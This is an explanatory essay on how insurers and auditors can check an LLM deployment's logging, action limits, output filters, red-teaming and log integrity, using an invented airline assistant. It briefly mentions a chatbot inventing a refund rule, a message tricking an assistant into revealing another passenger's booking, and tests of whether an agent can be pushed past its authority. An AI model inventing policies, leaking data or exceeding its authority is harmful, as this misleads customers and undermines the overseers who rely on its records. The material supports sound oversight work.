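# Which LLM deployment safeguards an outsider can verify

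## Who needs to check an LLM deployment, and what they are told about it

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. Companies use LLMs to answer customers, search internal documents, draft letters and, more and more, carry out small transactions such as refunds. For these uses, a company has to connect the model to documents, accounts and people. It usually also adds safeguards, which are measures around the model to prevent, limit or record harm.

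Two kinds of outsider, insurers and auditors, have reason to ask whether those safeguards exist and work. An insurer may have to pay when the system causes a loss, and an auditor may have to vouch for the system. Neither runs it, and most of what they know about it comes from the company that does.

### How a deployed system is put together

An invented airline has a customer assistant on its website that handles 100,000 conversations a month and answers from 400 pages of the airline's policies. It can refund up to $200 without approval, and it can transfer customers to staff.

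The airline rents its model from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that supplies the model over the internet. The airline is the deployer, the company that runs the system for its own customers or staff. It has added standing instructions (text placed before every conversation that sets out the assistant's job), a search engine for the 400 pages, and tools, which are ordinary software that can look up a booking or pay out money. Staff take over some of the conversations.

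Suppose a customer writes to an airline that her flight was cancelled and she wants her hotel bill paid. The airline's software finds the few policy passages about cancellations, combines them with the standing instructions and her message, and sends everything to the provider. The provider returns either text for the customer or a request to use a tool, such as one to refund $120 on her booking. The airline's own code then carries out or refuses any tool request.

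Safeguards can sit at several points along that path. Logging keeps a record of each conversation, including what the search found and what the tools did. Action limits are restrictions in the surrounding software on what the system can do, such as the $200 ceiling. Output filters are programs that check a reply before the customer sees it and block or change it if it breaks a rule. Retrieval grounding ties each answer to the passages the search found, so that the customer gets the airline's actual refund rule rather than one that merely sounds right. Human escalation hands a conversation to a person when the system cannot or should not settle it. Red-teaming is attacking the system on purpose to find its failures before customers or criminals find them.

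Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule, and the airline had to honour it. The airline paid CAD 812, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the case as its standard example of an unreliable system. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and maintains a certification standard for AI systems. The 36 co-authors include two more AIUC employees, along with people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI.

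A deployer that rents its model can expect to recover little of such money from the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports comparable terms at Anthropic and other providers. The main exception is intellectual property claims, which several providers cover for their customers. For losses from an invented refund policy or a defamatory or discriminatory answer, the cap applies, and the deployer pays the rest unless it has insurance.

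### What the underwriter and the auditor decide

An underwriter decides whether the insurer will take on a risk, on what terms, and for what premium, the price the policyholder pays up front, usually once a year. A claim is the policyholder's request for payment after a loss. Premiums have to cover claims over a large group of policyholders, so the underwriter needs a rough estimate of claim frequency (how often policyholders claim) and claim severity (the average cost of a claim), and then adds expenses and a margin.

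For AI, Trout and colleagues propose multiplying the severity of a failure by its probability and by how much the company uses the system. They would then adjust for the system's design, the industry, and the chance that one fault affects many policyholders at once. An underwriter using that formula would learn more from the airline's 100,000 conversations a month than from its revenue.

An auditor decides only whether the deployer's arrangements meet a stated set of requirements. Customers, regulators and underwriters may then rely on the auditor's report or certificate. The quality of audits probably varies a good deal. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance in the UK alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation body. They add that an assurance firm has far less money at stake in being right than an insurer has. That argument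 is convenient for an insurance seller, but it is hard to fault, because the auditor gets a fee whether or not its conclusion is right.

Both jobs depend on telling careful deployers from careless ones. Suppose ten airlines run assistants like the one above. Five of them test and watch the system closely, and each costs the insurer an average of $20,000 a year in claims. The other five do not, and each costs $100,000. An underwriter who cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone at least the average, $60,000. That is three times a careful airline's expected losses, so some careful airlines go without insurance. The average cost of those who remain then climbs towards $100,000, and the premium has to rise with it. This problem, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy insurance, is called adverse selection.

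Moral hazard arises after the airline signs the policy. Because the insurer will pay for wrong refunds, the airline has less reason to keep paying people to review the assistant's conversations.

Both problems also occur in other lines of insurance, where insurers handle them by inspecting, setting premiums based on what they find, and leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. CSIS regards the lack of inspection as the most fundamental failure in AI insurance. Underwriters cannot see which models a company runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes are in place.

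### The market for AI cover in late 2026

Most AI losses would today fall on policies whose wording never mentions AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) was under silent cover. The lead author's employer sells policies that explicitly cover AI, but CSIS likewise describes today's general business policies as "generally agreed to cover AI".

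Whether a silent policy pays can depend on how lawyers classify the loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cyber policy that covers "unauthorized access to a Computer System". If someone types a message that tricks the airline's assistant into revealing another passenger's booking, it is unclear whether that counts as unauthorized access, because the person was allowed to use the chat box. The insurer never priced this risk, and the airline will find out whether it is covered only after the loss.

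Insurers have little information with which to price AI risk. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses in the London insurance market, surveyed 144 participants in mid-2025 and concluded that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI", as quoted by CSIS. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues read the gap between these figures as a warning, but it is only a hint because the surveys used different questions and respondents.

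Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their coverage. In the United States, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language that insurers can adopt. It published six generative AI exclusion forms in July 2025, and the ones for general liability policies took effect in January 2026. The broadest of these removes coverage for physical injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation (which insurers call "personal and advertising injury") if they arise from generative AI, according to Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Two narrower forms remove parts of that coverage.

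These three forms matter less to the invented airline than the headlines suggest, because a general liability policy was already unlikely to cover a wrongly promised refund, which is neither an injury nor property damage. The airline would look instead to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. Insurers are adding AI exclusions to that insurance too. The US insurer W. R. Berkley filed one in late 2025 for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies, according to Leung and colleagues. Its proposed wording, as CSIS quotes it, bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it would apply even if the other side only alleged that AI was involved.

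The count that most articles repeat comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace with its own policies to sell. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, with 2,369 of them in force. In mid-2025 there were none. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. On 10 July ISO confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

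None of these figures shows how many companies have lost cover. The 2,369 are filing records, not policies, although the headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, conflates the two. An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion may choose not to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally makes the same distinction between filing an exclusion and applying it, but she also says that most companies have already lost protection they assumed they had, often without notice. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk. CSIS expects the main loss of cover to come at future renewals. The loss so far may well fall between these two accounts, since policies usually run for a year and many have come up for renewal since January,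 but none of these sources gives a count of policies.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broadly worded AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

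The dedicated market does exist, and it is small. These are some of the policies and add-ons that name AI, with details from CSIS and Leung and colleagues:

| Start | Seller | What the cover does |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Munich Re (aiSure) | Pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level |
| October 2024 | AXA XL | Adds some generative AI losses to a cyber policy, for companies with their own models |
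| April 2025 | Armilla | Covers false output, underperformance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million |
| July 2025 | AIUC | Covers failures of AI agents, up to $50 million, with an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| January 2026 | Testudo | Covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI |
| March 2026 | HSB, part of Munich Re | Covers AI liability for small businesses |
| June 2026 | CFC | Writes explicit AI cover into seven existing product lines |

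The airline could not use all of these. AXA XL's add-on excludes companies that only use someone else's model, as the airline does. Leung and colleagues found eight products whose public materials claim to cover false answers, more than for most of the 55 AI threats they examined. They relied on insurers' public statements rather than signed contracts, and they warn that a stricter reading would find substantially less cover.

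### What the underwriter hears

Insurers that write AI cover usually ask about the system through a questionnaire. Beazley, a London insurer, now requires applicants to answer structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Trout and colleagues suggest asking first whether the system is customer-facing and whether it recommends actions or carries them out. Their list then covers input and output filtering, access controls, test results, incident logs and the procedure for handing a case to a person, ideally with figures on how often staff overrule the system.

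Little of this appears among the standard cyber controls, such as multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Kenneally checked whether a standard cyber control would have helped in each of 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. She found that none applied in 329 of them (92 percent) and that controls would have helped only partially in the other 28. She did the coding herself and has a product to sell based on the finding, so the exact share deserves some caution. It is still easy to believe that standard controls don't address most incidents. For example, MFA would not stop an assistant from promising a refund that the policy does not allow, because nobody has broken in.

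Policyholders often answer questionnaires wrongly, Trout and colleagues note, sometimes from misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose, and the answers describe one moment in the year while the system keeps changing. Better questions do not fix these problems. The invented airline would state that it keeps logs, caps refunds, filters replies, grounds answers in its policy pages, passes hard cases to staff and has had the system red-teamed. Each of those is a self-declaration, the deployer's own statement that a safeguard is in place, which nobody has checked. An airline could say in good faith that it filters replies even if it filters only the English ones.

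## What counts as confirming a safeguard

To judge a safeguard's value, an outsider has to confirm its existence, reach and effectiveness. Existence means that the company has installed the safeguard. Reach is the share of the system's traffic, users and routes it covers. Effectiveness is how often it stops or catches what it targets.

Suppose the invented airline's output filter checks only English replies, which leaves out a fifth of the month's conversations, and catches 90% of the bad replies it checks. If bad replies are equally common in every language, the filter stops 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. Out of 500 bad replies a month, it misses 40 and never checks another 100, so 140 get through. Even if it caught every bad reply in English, the 100 in other languages would still get through.

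### Design and operation

Auditors, who call safeguards "controls", distinguish between whether a control is well designed and whether it operated throughout a period. A well-designed control would do its job if it worked as described. The airline's $200 ceiling would have a design fault if it applied to each refund but not to each customer's total, because someone who asked three times could collect $600 even if the ceiling were always enforced. If the ceiling were well designed but engineers switched it off for nine days in August, it would have failed in operation.

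SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about companies that provide services to other organisations, follow this distinction. A type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the company's controls on a single date. A type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022), and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout.

For many ordinary controls, such as closing an employee's account when they leave, showing that the control operated is nearly enough to show that it works. But an output filter can run on every reply for a year and still miss half the bad ones. Proof that it ran shows that the filter exists and which replies it covers, but somebody still has to measure what share of the bad replies it catches.

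### Six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US-listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. An auditor cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind. These principles carry over fairly easily from financial audits to LLM safeguards.

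This table applies them to the invented airline. The effort column holds rough estimates of the outsider's time, not market prices.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | Access needed | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Nothing by itself | A form or a call | Under an hour |
| Written policy | What the company intends | Documents | A few hours |
| Configuration shown on screen | Existence, on that day | A session with an engineer | Half a day |
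| Records the outsider samples | Existence and reach over a period, some effectiveness | The full log | Several days |
| Outside test | Effectiveness on the cases tried | The live system or an exact copy | Days to weeks |
| Automatic telemetry | Existence and reach, continuously | A data feed | Costly to set up, cheap to run |

Insurers' application forms collect self-declarations. Auditors normally question staff, but under the PCAOB standard the answers alone cannot support a conclusion that a control is effective.

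A written policy shows that somebody decided what should happen. An outsider can read the rule for passing customers to staff and judge whether its design is sensible, but can't tell from the rule whether the engineers built what it describes.

When an engineer opens the settings page and shows an outsider that the filter is on, the outsider has direct evidence that the filter exists. The PCAOB warns that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may behave differently when someone is watching. With software, the engineer also chooses which screen to show, so the settings might belong to the website's assistant while the phone app runs without a filter.

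Sampled records cover a longer period, provided that the outsider chooses them. Auditors may select items that look suspicious or involve large sums, but the PCAOB does not let them project the results to the items they did not select. Forty conversations chosen by the airline's own staff would be even weaker evidence.

The outsider also needs to know that the log is complete. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, for auditing companies that build models. Under these guidelines, auditors obtain a complete inventory of models, check it against training logs and deployment systems, and only then draw a sample. An auditor of the airline could do much the same with a list of every website, app and phone line on which the assistant answers.

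An outside test produces evidence that the deployer has not handled. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Benchmarks are standard question sets whose scores allow comparison between systems. They are useful for a first sorting and less so for pricing one deployment.
- Performance evaluations measure how often the system fails under the conditions it will actually meet. For the airline, that might mean 500 typical questions about cancellations and baggage.
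- Red-teaming gives an idea of how bad the worst failures could be.
- Chaos testing introduces faults on purpose. A tester might disconnect the search engine from a copy of the airline's assistant and see whether it admits that it cannot find the policy or makes one up.

Testing a deployed assistant with hostile messages shows what the whole system did, but often not why. If the assistant gives no harmful reply to 200 hostile messages, the filter may have blocked some of them, or the model may have refused them all itself. To tell whether the filter made a difference, the tester needs a copy of the system in which the filter can be switched off. If 40 of the 200 messages succeed without the filter and 4 succeed with it, the filter stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

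Telemetry is usage and configuration data that the running system sends out automatically. It is the only evidence in the table that keeps arriving after the outsider has finished checking. Trout and colleagues list what a model provider or cloud company could pass to an insurer, including whether the provider's content filter is on, how often it blocks requests, which tools the system calls and how often it takes high-impact actions such as payments. Aggregated data could also show that a customer-service assistant has started giving financial advice.

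Telemetry is the best evidence only of a safeguard's existence and reach. A count of blocked replies doesn't show how many harmful ones got through, and an outside test is better evidence of that. A model provider also can't see a filter that the airline runs on its own servers after the reply arrives. If the airline sends that data itself, the outsider is again checking company records. The arrangement is also mostly a plan. Trout and colleagues place it in a second stage of the market, after a period of frequent audits, and recommend that insurers begin forming the partnerships it would need.

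### What 300 clean conversations prove

An outsider who checks *n* random conversations and finds no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in at most roughly 3/*n* of conversations. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To derive it, let *p* be the share of conversations in which the assistant fails. The probability that *n* random conversations are all free of failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the outsider can rule out any *p* that makes this probability less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

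For 300 conversations the limit is 3/300, or 1%. The airline handles 100,000 conversations a month, so a clean sample of 300 cannot rule out 1,000 failures a month. A clean sample of 3,000 lowers the limit to 100 failures a month, and a clean sample of 30,000 lowers it to 10. At three minutes a conversation, reading 300 takes 15 hours and reading 30,000 takes 1,500 hours.

If the reader finds one failure among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Readers also miss failures, because an invented refund rule looks real to anybody who has not checked the policy pages. If a reader spots only half of all failures, the limit when none are found doubles from 1% to 2%.

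A random sample of all conversations is also a poor way to check a safeguard that matters in only a few of them. Suppose 2,000 of the month's conversations end in a refund. A sample of 300 would contain about six of those, and even if a third of all refunds were wrong, all six would look right about 9% of the time. The outsider should sample from the refunds instead. Some rules, such as the $200 ceiling, don't require sampling because a script can easily check all 2,000 payment records. The PCAOB standard lists automation as one reason to examine every item.

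The rule applies to outside tests too. No failures on 300 test questions puts the failure rate below about 1%, but only for questions drawn the same way. If the tester wrote them all in tidy English, the rate may be different for customers typing on phones at a departure gate. The figure also applies only to the system as it was during the test, and deployers change their systems often.

### Who can get in

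How much of this an outsider can do depends on what access the deployer gives. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by what they can obtain. Black-box access covers only the system's inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Grey-box access adds the deployer's logs, standing instructions, document stores and records of tool use. White-box access includes the model's trained weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data.

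Papers use different labels for the access auditors get, so an auditor's contract should name the records the auditor needs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses "outside-the-box" for access to documentation, data and other information about a system's development and deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, uses "gray-box" for access to model internals.

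The hypothetical airline rents its model, so it could not grant white-box access. This matters little for most of the safeguards, because the log, the refund ceiling, the filter, the policy pages and the handover to staff are all outside the model, and an outsider can inspect them with grey-box access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outsiders examining the largest developers' systems often get only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that no single party sees everything, because internal teams have the deepest technical access but users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

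*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that the debate over model access overlooks how much data and computing power auditors need, and that more of either can make an audit possible when a company refuses access to the model. The rule of three supports this for an ordinary deployer. An underwriter would learn more about the airline's assistant from 3,000 random conversations than from the model's weights.

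The law does little to help outsiders confirm a safeguard. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Some proposed federal legislation would also require audits of frontier companies. An airline that rents a model is not one of these developers, so these audit rules give nobody a right to inspect its assistant.

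Public authorities are the main exception. A bank's supervisor, for instance, can usually demand the bank's records, but it does not collect them for underwriters. US-listed companies also have outside auditors who examine internal controls over financial reporting under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. Such an auditor would care about the airline's assistant only if its refunds could distort the accounts, and at $200 each they probably could not.

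Everyone else has to negotiate access. An auditor gets it through the contract with the company that hires it, and an underwriter can make it a condition of the policy. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants who give testers deeper access, but acknowledge that this access creates security risks for the applicant and takes up staff time.

### What certificates prove

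A deployer may offer a certificate or an auditor's report so that each new underwriter does not have to repeat the checks. The four frameworks that come up most often prove quite different things. The differences show in how each would treat an invented refund rule, the failure that cost Air Canada money.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers a company's management system for AI, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to run its AI projects. According to Trout and colleagues, the standard never mentions invented answers. The nearest requirement is control 6.2.4, on verification and validation, which requires a company to define and document how it checks its AI systems. The assessor needs to see those documented measures. Trout and colleagues also say the standard requires reliability testing but sets no score, which would mean an airline could record a poor result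 and still conform. Trout's employer has a competing standard, but the paper discloses this and names that standard's drawbacks.

In a SOC 2 report, an auditor judges the controls a company describes against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. One common control is removing the access of staff who leave. According to an auditor's account on the Cloud Security Alliance website, the auditor for a type 2 report takes a sample from the list of people who left during the period and checks in the company's ticketing system that the company revoked each person's access and recorded doing so. This is good evidence that the control operated, of the kind in the fourth row of the table above.

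A SOC 2 report may not cover the assistant. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks specific to AI agents fall outside the scope of SOC 2. But a type 2 report lists each test and its result, so an underwriter can check whether anyone tested the output filter. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) states that management may leave its suppliers out of the report, so the airline's report could omit the model provider. It also states that only people who know enough about the system may use the report, and its examples of such people include customers, business partners and regulators but not insurers.

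The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix gets closer to the LLM itself. It is a catalogue of controls, and the Alliance's certification programme, STAR for AI, uses it. Requirement AIS-10, Output Validation, says that a company must validate, filter, modify or block output as necessary. The steps for checking it are in the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), written for companies that build applications on top of models, as the airline did. The auditor must see:

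- documented processes and technical controls for checking output;
- technical measures, actually in place, that detect unsafe output;
- regular red-teaming aimed at unsafe output, with findings that led to improvements;
- defined measures of unsafe output, and regular reviews of those measures and of the controls.

Those steps don't require a filter to catch any particular share of bad replies, so an airline whose filter stops half of them could satisfy the auditor by measuring that rate, reviewing it and working to improve it. The steps also deal mostly with attacks and unsafe content, whereas an invented refund rule is polite and looks harmless. Trout and colleagues still think the general requirement covers invented answers.

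AIUC-1, the standard of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is the only one of the four that names invented answers as a problem and requires repeated tests for them. Under requirement D002, outside experts must run these tests at least every three months. Their report must include the categories of risk tested, the method, the findings, and a record of fixes with deadlines, according to an unofficial copy of the evidence list at myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Trout and colleagues say that certification depends on reaching set scores. Neither the published requirement nor the copied evidence item gives those scores, so an underwriter should ask for them.

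In July 2026 the company sent the standard's text to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* describes a case close to the airline's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The assessor examines the settings that restrict the payment tool, the transaction limits and the records of tool use. A separate test then checks whether the agent can be made to exceed its authority. This combination of configuration, records and an outside test is about as much as anyone can currently ask for. Human approval of sensitive payments is optional, so a certificate does not show that a person looks at any refund.

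The weak point is that AIUC has several roles in the process. Auditors accredited by AIUC review the evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Schellman, an accredited auditor, describes an earlier step in which AIUC's team helps the company close its gaps. AIUC then tests the result and also sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies they rated. The founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified bad systems. This is a fair reply, but its strength depends on how much of each claim AIUC pays itself.

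Zeltser also points out that the company being certified picks its own auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which system to submit. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly result.

AIUC says in its submission that certification shows conformity with stated criteria and should not be confused with an assessment of whether a particular deployment's controls are well designed and working. It adds that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has configured its own system properly. The airline therefore cannot answer a question about its filter by forwarding the model provider's certificates.

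### What underwriters should ask

Trout and colleagues think a well-designed certification could supply much, perhaps all, of the documentation an underwriter needs. Until one does, they suggest asking directly. Beyond the questions on filters, access, test results and handovers, their list includes:

- How much can the system do without a person, and how open-ended is its task?
- Is it one agent or several working together, and does it handle voice, images or code as well as text?
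- How far does its output depart from the material it receives?
- Can the company show that it tracks versions and can reverse a bad change?
- What happens when a component fails, and are there limits on how fast the system can act?
- Where did any training data come from?
- Do staff have a plan for incidents, and do they report near misses?
- What do customers see that tells them they are dealing with AI?
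- Who is responsible for AI risk, what powers does that person have, and what is their record?

An underwriter can check several of these safeguards against records. For example, a company that can reverse a bad change will usually have a log of past reversals.

Answers to the question about the responsible person are harder to check, but Trout and colleagues count them among the most valuable information an underwriter can get. They suggest finding out whether the person can explain the main safeguards and knows practices such as the "rule of two". Under that rule, an agent should have at most two of three powers: to process input from untrusted people, to see private data, and to communicate externally or make significant changes inside the company's systems. The invented airline's assistant has all three, because it reads messages from anyone, looks up bookings and pays refunds. The manager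 in charge of it should be able to explain why the airline accepts that.

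## Logs: checking that they are complete, unaltered and usable after a loss

Suppose a customer tells the invented airline in September that its assistant promised in March to pay her hotel bill. The airline pays her and claims on its insurance. The insurer's claims adjuster, who decides whether the policy covers a loss and how much to pay, has to find out what the assistant told the customer and why. Trout and colleagues warn that without logs, an adjuster has little to go on except the policyholder's story.

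### What the log has to contain

A transcript would show what the assistant promised, but not whether the promise came from an outdated policy page, a changed instruction or a hallucination. In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between reconstructing an event and reconstructing the state of the system. Their framework, CER, gives a deployment separate scores from 0 to 3 for the limits on what the system can do, the evidence it leaves behind, and whether insurance would cover the loss.

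For the evidence to support a claim, an independent reviewer must be able to answer five questions from it:

1. What state was the system in at the time?
2. Which inputs and background material shaped its behaviour?
3. Which controls and permissions were in force?
4. What did it write or do?
5. How did that lead to the loss?

Leung and colleagues consider records inadequate for a claim if they leave any of the five questions unanswered. They sort the necessary records into seven families, which this table applies to the hotel complaint.

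| Family of records | What the airline would need |
|---|---|
| Instructions and policy | The standing instructions, filter settings and handover rules in force that day |
| Input and context | The customer's messages and the policy passages the search found |
| Model and vendor | The provider, model version and settings |
| Tools and identities | Each tool call, with the booking, the amount and the account that made it |
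| People and governance | Staff approvals, overrides and takeovers |
| Output, action and business effect | The reply as the customer saw it, and any refund paid |
| Loss and claim | The complaint, the hotel bill, the payment and the notice to the insurer |

Some of these are easy to record badly. If the log holds only the number of the policy page, and the airline rewrote the page in May, nobody can tell what the assistant read in March. The log should hold the passage itself or point to a saved version. Tool calls need their details too. An entry reading "refund tool called" would be of little use without the amount. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the minimum audit fields in one draft internet standard include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

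Leung and colleagues think an unalterable record of the model's version, settings, inputs and outputs is enough for most claims, so the airline does not have to preserve the model unless the dispute is about the model's behaviour.

The records often exist, but nobody can put them together. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version was live, which instructions were active and who approved the release. In many companies, that information is spread over development tools, configuration files and email threads. Using the same conversation number in every system would make these records much easier to join up.

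### The evidence score

Leung and colleagues score the evidence for a particular kind of loss as follows:

- **0:** nobody can reliably reconstruct what happened.
- **1:** some logs exist, but they are incomplete, already deleted or not connected to each other or to the loss.
- **2:** the company keeps the main records and can link them across the model, accounts, tools and business systems.
- **3:** the records are good enough for an audit, a regulator's review or an insurance claim.

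They give Air Canada a 1 for the chatbot case. The customer had kept evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but the public decision does not show that the airline produced the chatbot's instructions, retrieved text or model records. The score is based only on the public record, and Air Canada may have had more in its files.

The score works better as a checklist than as a measurement. Nobody has tested it against a large set of insurance claims, and Leung and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether different assessors would give the same score. They also see a moral hazard. If underwriters reward a score of 2, companies have a reason to keep the records that make them look good and discard the rest, so an outsider has to check the log for missing records as well as read it.

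### Retention settings and planted conversations

The easiest check is to have an engineer open the retention settings and show what the system records, on which channels, how long it keeps the records and who can delete them. A general company policy is not enough evidence. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Leung and colleagues recommend basing the retention period on how long claims can take to arrive, and 90 days would be too short for the hotel complaint.

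The outsider can then chat with the assistant as an ordinary customer, on the website and in the app, in several languages, and save a copy of each exchange. Some chats should end halfway, some should reach a member of staff, and a few should trigger a refund on a test booking. Weeks later, the outsider gives the airline the times and booking numbers and asks for the complete records to compare with the saved copies. The outsider can also test the retention settings by requesting a few more records shortly before the stated retention period ends.

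If the airline returns all 75 planted conversations, the outsider can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 4% of similar conversations go unrecorded. At three minutes each, the 75 conversations take less than four hours. The test fails if staff can recognise the planted conversations, so the auditor should not send them all from its office network. The returned records also show what the log leaves out, such as the retrieved passages.

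### Comparing the log with an independent count

An outsider can also compare the log with the model provider's bill, which covers the whole month rather than the small sample that planted conversations provide. Providers usually charge for the text processed and report the number of requests, so the outsider has to convert these figures into conversations. Suppose the airline's log holds 100,000 conversations averaging five requests each, or 500,000 requests, but the provider's usage report shows 520,000. At the same average, the extra 20,000 requests represent 4,000 conversations missing from the log, or about 4% of the total.

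There are several innocent explanations to rule out first:

- Engineers tested the assistant on the same account, or another of the airline's applications shares it.
- The software repeated requests that timed out, and the provider charged for both attempts.
- The airline and the provider close the month in different time zones.
- The assistant makes background requests, for instance to summarise a conversation for staff, and the log leaves these out.
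- The airline deleted some conversations because customers asked it to.

Usage figures broken down by day and by application will settle most of these. If 4,000 conversations are still missing, their pattern matters more than their number. A gap on a single weekend suggests an outage, whereas a gap confined to the phone app suggests that nobody connected the app to the log. A 4% gap could also contain most of the conversations that lead to claims. If the assistant gives 500 bad replies a month, all of them could be among the missing 4,000 conversations.

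A log can have the right total and still be incomplete, because 4,000 duplicates would offset 4,000 missing conversations. Zhao recommends matching individual entries between the log and the provider's records, in both directions. This finds requests missing from the log, as well as log entries with no matching provider record, which are duplicates, errors or inventions.

The outside record must also come from a system that every relevant action has to pass through. The provider's bill would miss any conversations the airline sent to a second provider. For refunds, the payment system's records are a better comparison. Each of the month's 2,000 refunds should match a logged tool call with the same booking and amount, and each logged refund should match a payment.

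### Testing for alteration

Even if a log was complete at first, somebody may have changed it later. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may do, describes a design in which each log entry has a sequence number and stores the previous entry's hash. The entry's own hash is computed from that earlier hash, the sequence number and the entry's contents.

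If an employee changes entry 500 so that a $180 refund becomes $80, the entry no longer matches its hash. If the employee recomputes that hash, it no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501, and updating entry 501 breaks the link to 502. The employee has to redo every later entry to hide the change.

Someone with full control of the log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash with a short script, or cut off the most recent entries without breaking any link. The latest hash therefore has to be stored regularly where the airline can't change it, for example by sending it to the underwriter every night. The outsider can later recompute the chain up to any of those nights and compare the result with the hash the underwriter received. To test the checking tool, the outsider can change one character in a copy of the log and see whether the tool finds the break.

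The airline can also protect the log with write-once storage. Its software saves each entry with a date, and the storage service refuses to change or delete the entry before then. An outsider can read the lock setting on screen and watch an engineer try to delete a locked entry. Some services offer a weaker lock that certain administrators can override, so it is worth asking which kind the airline uses.

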